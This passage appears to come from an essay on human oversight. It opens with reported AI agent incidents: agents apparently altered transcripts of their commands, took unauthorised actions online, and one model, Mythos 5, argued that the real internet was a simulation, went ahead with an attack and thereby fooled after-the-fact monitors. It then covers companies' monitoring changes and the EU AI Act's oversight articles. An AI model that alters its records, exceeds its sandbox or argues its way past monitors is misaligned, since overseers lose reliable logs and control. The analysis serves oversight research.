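The agents could also affect the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated showed, in places, a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read, a claim METR did not set out to check. The level transmitter at Texas City was badly wrong, but nobody was deliberately falsifying its readings. Someone who reviews an agent's own record has to allow for the possibility that the agent altered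 it, which makes a separate network log more valuable.

Testers who know the state of the sandbox can still have difficulty controlling the agents in it. ComplexDiscovery reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a test and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, though it found no resulting harm.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI has expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. This monitoring had previously focused more on the company's internal coding agents than on research tests. The system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

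OpenAI expects staff who are paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the alerts themselves. On 27 June the on-call staff let a test continue and, as far as OpenAI reports, did not have to show that it was safe. Under the new rule, they would have had to establish that the alert was false to let the test run. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop a test, and it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

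The pause rule's success will depend on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI does not give. The experiments Schuler reviewed suggest that too many false warnings would weaken the response. A team that must stop valuable work for every doubtful alert will be under pressure to find reasons to dismiss alerts.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this judgement after the event, knowing what to look for, as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash with new software. An earlier page would also have helped only if the team responded well to it, and the on-call staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach.

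Anthropic now has a program that blocks an agent's action if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has asked outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, to let the model attempt an escape under close supervision first, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to monitor each run live. This settles part of the question left open in the spring, because checking the connection is now the testing partner's job.

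Another of Anthropic's rules is that testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the second sentence becomes false and encourages the model to treat real computers as part of the exercise, while the first still applies. The same principle would help human monitors. The instruction "Look for conflicts yourself" would have been useful to the Zurich controller whether or not he had understood that his visual alert was off.

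Better wording alone might not have prevented the incidents. In July, Anthropic thought they were mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this. Researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's record with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

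Anthropic tried some of its new after-the-fact monitoring programs on the old transcripts, and they missed this incident because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in the company's own tests.

In a separate programme that screens training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It has not said how many flags were false or how much time reviewers had for each, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were careless, overloaded or reasonably sceptical. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

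METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. In October, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) that METR's researchers were also getting the same access to internal systems as employees. They can therefore ask who was supposed to be reading the network logs, a question METR's review at OpenAI did not cover.

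## The EU AI Act's requirements for human overseers

Nobody has established who was supposed to read the network logs from Anthropic's tests. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to decide in advance who will oversee them. Companies that build these systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them. The Act is therefore a good test of whether a law can guarantee that monitors are briefed and have a clear duty.

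The provider is the company that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The overseer is the person who watches the system for the deployer. If a hospital buys a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the triage nurse who checks the program's ratings is the overseer. The insurance reviewer is probably outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not drafting letters to claimants.

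### When the rules apply

The general starting date for these rules was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Kind of system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
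| Already on the market by then, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already on the market by then, and intended for others | Only after a significant change in its design |

For the last two rows, the relevant date is when the provider first sold that model of the system. A private hospital could buy an older triage program in 2029 and remain outside the rules as long as the design stayed much the same.

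The Act's duty on staff "AI literacy" already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, lists five things that a provider must enable overseers to do. Each has a counterpart in the earlier cases.

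| Point | The overseer must be able to | Monitors who had trouble with this |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance | The Zurich controller, who did not know what fallback mode disabled |
| (b) | Remain aware that people may rely on its output too much (automation bias) | The Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis |
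| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The Callaway crew, who thought the dark alarm windows were working |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The Tupolev's crew, who had unclear rules about which instruction to follow |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The Buncefield supervisors, whose emergency stop button nobody had connected |

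Point (a) comes closest to requiring a briefing. But a nurse who understands the program perfectly may still miss a slow decline, as many of Tan and colleagues' participants did. A provider could help by showing her how often staff have recently corrected the program's ratings. Article 14 allows such a display but doesn't require it, whereas the American grid rule requires a notice to operators when their alarm processor fails.

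Point (b) requires only that the provider enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, and a paragraph in the manual might satisfy that. General warnings have had weak and mixed effects in experiments on people who check AI output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a duty aimed at providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness. Point (b) also refers to reliance on a system's output, while FirstEnergy's operators relied on the absence of alarms.

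The nurse needs point (c) because a rating of "can wait" could mean that the program found no warning signs or that it had too little information to find any. If the screen looks the same in both cases, she can't interpret it correctly however carefully she reads it.

Points (d) and (e) give the overseer power over the system, but she also needs to know when to use it. If the nurse stops the triage program, the department has to sort patients by hand. Whether that is a safe state depends on how many nurses are on duty and how recently they have practised doing this, which the provider doesn't control.

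Article 14 also requires a specific check for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of such a system, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

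### Instructions for the deployer

The provider's main briefing is the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's purpose, how accurate it was in testing, what might reduce that accuracy, how to interpret its output and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures and any maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

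This information would answer many of the questions that monitors in the earlier cases could not. A triage nurse who learned that the program was less reliable for elderly patients could check those patients more closely. But the instructions are for the deployer, in this case the hospital, and Article 13 doesn't require the hospital to give them to her. Accuracy figures can also mislead, as "90% accurate" would for the insurance reviewer who wants to know how many flags are genuine. The provider must say which measure it used, but Article 13 doesn't require it to report the share of "can wait" ratings that are wrong, which is probably the figure the nurse needs most.

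The instructions also describe the system as the provider tested it. They must cover changes the provider had already planned when the system passed its initial conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. This requirement does not cover an unexpected loss of accuracy, because the provider did not plan it.

### Assigning the job

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This improves on leaving the job to whoever is available, and would rule out assigning people without suitable training, as happened in Zurich and at FirstEnergy.

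The article does not define "necessary". It sets no limit on how many ratings a nurse may have to check in an hour and no test of whether she can recognise a wrong one. The hospital also remains free to organise its own staff. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time and current information about the program, but a hospital that wanted to save money could read it more narrowly. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must write guidelines, so more detail may follow. National authorities can also issue guidance, as Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has done on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

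Deployers may also overlook these duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act reports that many of them regard Article 26 as the vendor's job.

### Who has to tell the overseer about a change?

No article expressly requires a provider or deployer to tell the overseer promptly that a system has degraded or changed. Others have clearer rights to information. Under Article 26, a hospital must tell patients when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and an employer must tell workers before using one on them. The Omnibus also requires a provider to share known limitations and failure modes with a company that takes over as provider, for example by adapting the system to a high-risk use.

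A duty to tell the nurse can still be inferred from Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system for as long as it is in use. A nurse who doesn't know that the program has got worse can hardly do that. The instructions must also be correct, so a provider should revise an accuracy figure that is no longer true. This reading seems sensible to me, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should tell the nurse. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also describes transparency as something to provide before a system goes on the market.

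News of a loss of accuracy could reach her through several other rules, but it could stop at any stage.

| Stage | Rule | Where the news could stop |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier changes the AI model inside the system | Article 25: the supplier and provider agree in writing what information the provider needs | The agreement may not cover every update |
| The provider checks performance after sale | Article 72: it must collect and analyse data throughout the system's life | The article sets no frequency, and hospitals may not send data |
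| The provider tells the hospital | Article 20: it must act immediately if the system breaks the rules, and inform deployers "where applicable" | The provider may think the loss is too small to break the rules |
| The hospital notices a problem | Article 26: it must inform the provider, and suspend the system if there is a risk to health, safety or rights | Somebody has to notice first |
| The provider reports a serious incident | Article 73: the report goes to the authorities | The harm has already happened, and the report does not go to the overseer |
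| The hospital tells the nurse | No express rule | The message may stay with management or the IT department |

*Article 72* is mainly meant to let providers check that their systems still comply. According to *Recital 155*, it also helps them improve their systems and correct problems in good time. Providers could do all of this without telling the nurses who oversee the systems. They could also fix, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty system under *Article 20* without telling those nurses.

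Incident reporting is even less suited to briefing the human overseer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the vague threshold for calling an incident serious, which determines whether anyone reports the incident.

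### A triage program after an update

Suppose the hospital starts using a newly released triage program in January 2028, and an update in March makes it worse at recognising urgent abdominal pain in elderly patients. The following figures are invented. The hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day, 20 of them urgent. The program misses two of the urgent patients before the update and four afterwards. In both periods, it wrongly rates nine of the other 180 as urgent.

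The program now misses twice as many urgent patients, but its overall accuracy has fallen only from 94.5% to 93.5%. A provider that monitors overall accuracy might reasonably conclude that nothing important has changed and see no reason to correct the program or inform the hospital.

The nurses are unlikely to notice either. If they catch 30% of the program's misses, the department catches 0.6 a day before the update and 1.2 a day after it. With one triage nurse on each of three daily shifts, each nurse goes from catching one miss every five shifts to two. Like the Buncefield supervisors with the sticking gauge, each nurse sees too little to recognise the pattern.

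Suppose that a nurse who knows about the weakness examines the affected patients more closely and catches 70% of the misses. The department would then overlook 1.2 urgent patients a day instead of 2.8, so for each day that the message is delayed, 1.6 more patients would miss a timely examination.

If a patient is seriously harmed before anyone spots the problem, the hospital must inform the provider immediately. The provider must report the incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a probable link to the program, and within 15 days, or 10 if the patient has died. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. If the provider and the authority took the full 22 days, about 35 more urgent patients would go unrecognised than if the nurses had been told on the first day. The hospital could avoid much of this by suspending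 the program or warning the nurses itself.

If the program also counts as a medical device, reports of harm to health follow the device rules, and the Act's own reporting covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit many of the provider's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the device rules protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The hospital's duties under Article 26 would stay the same.

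The provider might instead discover the problem quickly and email the hospital. If the email went only to the IT department, the nurses might remain as uninformed as FirstEnergy's operators. A useful message would reach the triage desk and tell the nurses what to do, for example: "Since Tuesday the program has underrated the urgency of abdominal pain in patients over 70. Examine these patients yourself before accepting 'can wait'."

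The hospital can arrange this without a new law. Its contract could require notice of every update, with separate accuracy figures for urgent patients, and the hospital could make the nurse in charge responsible for passing the notice on. The Commission could also recommend this arrangement in its guidelines on Article 26, or in the template for monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027.

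### Ben Green's objection

Even a nurse who receives the message may be unable to do what the law expects of her. Ben Green makes a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some of these policies restrict fully automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

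Green argues that people cannot reliably perform the role these policies give them. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and often do no better when given explanations of the algorithm's advice. He argues that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseer. He proposes requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

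His argument applies to much of the Act, although he wrote about governments and the Act also covers companies. Article 14 gives overseers particular responsibility for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Those risks are likely to be the hardest to see, since the provider's tests and design work have failed to remove them. Bainbridge made a similar complaint about industrial automation in 1983.

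### Designing and testing oversight

One reply is that overseers' ability depends on how an organisation designs and supports the job. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. An organisation can influence all four, for example by letting overseers see the system fail during training, which helped the Berlin students.

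I think this is a good answer to the claim that people can't oversee AI, but a weaker defence of the Act. Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so he and his critics differ mainly over what should happen without it. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas a provider under the Act might argue that suitable controls and instructions are enough. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives an authority some grounds to ask for more.

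### Oversight as accountability

Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for people in automated decisions, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects and being accountable for it. A patient the program has sent to the waiting room can ask the nurse why and get her to reconsider. That has some value even if the nurse rarely finds an error on her own.

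It is fair to hold the nurse accountable only for things she knew about and could change. If she is blamed for anything else, Green's worry about shifted blame is justified. The criminal case in Tempe, for instance, dealt only with the operator. The Act is better here because its fines apply to providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. But it doesn't protect a nurse from her employer or from a negligence claim, and a record that she was formally in charge could count against her.

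A provider and a hospital could estimate how much oversight to expect by planting errors in realistic practice cases and telling only half the nurses about the program's new weakness. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to draw on research into automation bias, and such standards could include this kind of test. But lawmakers postponed the rules in July 2026, partly because the standards were delayed.
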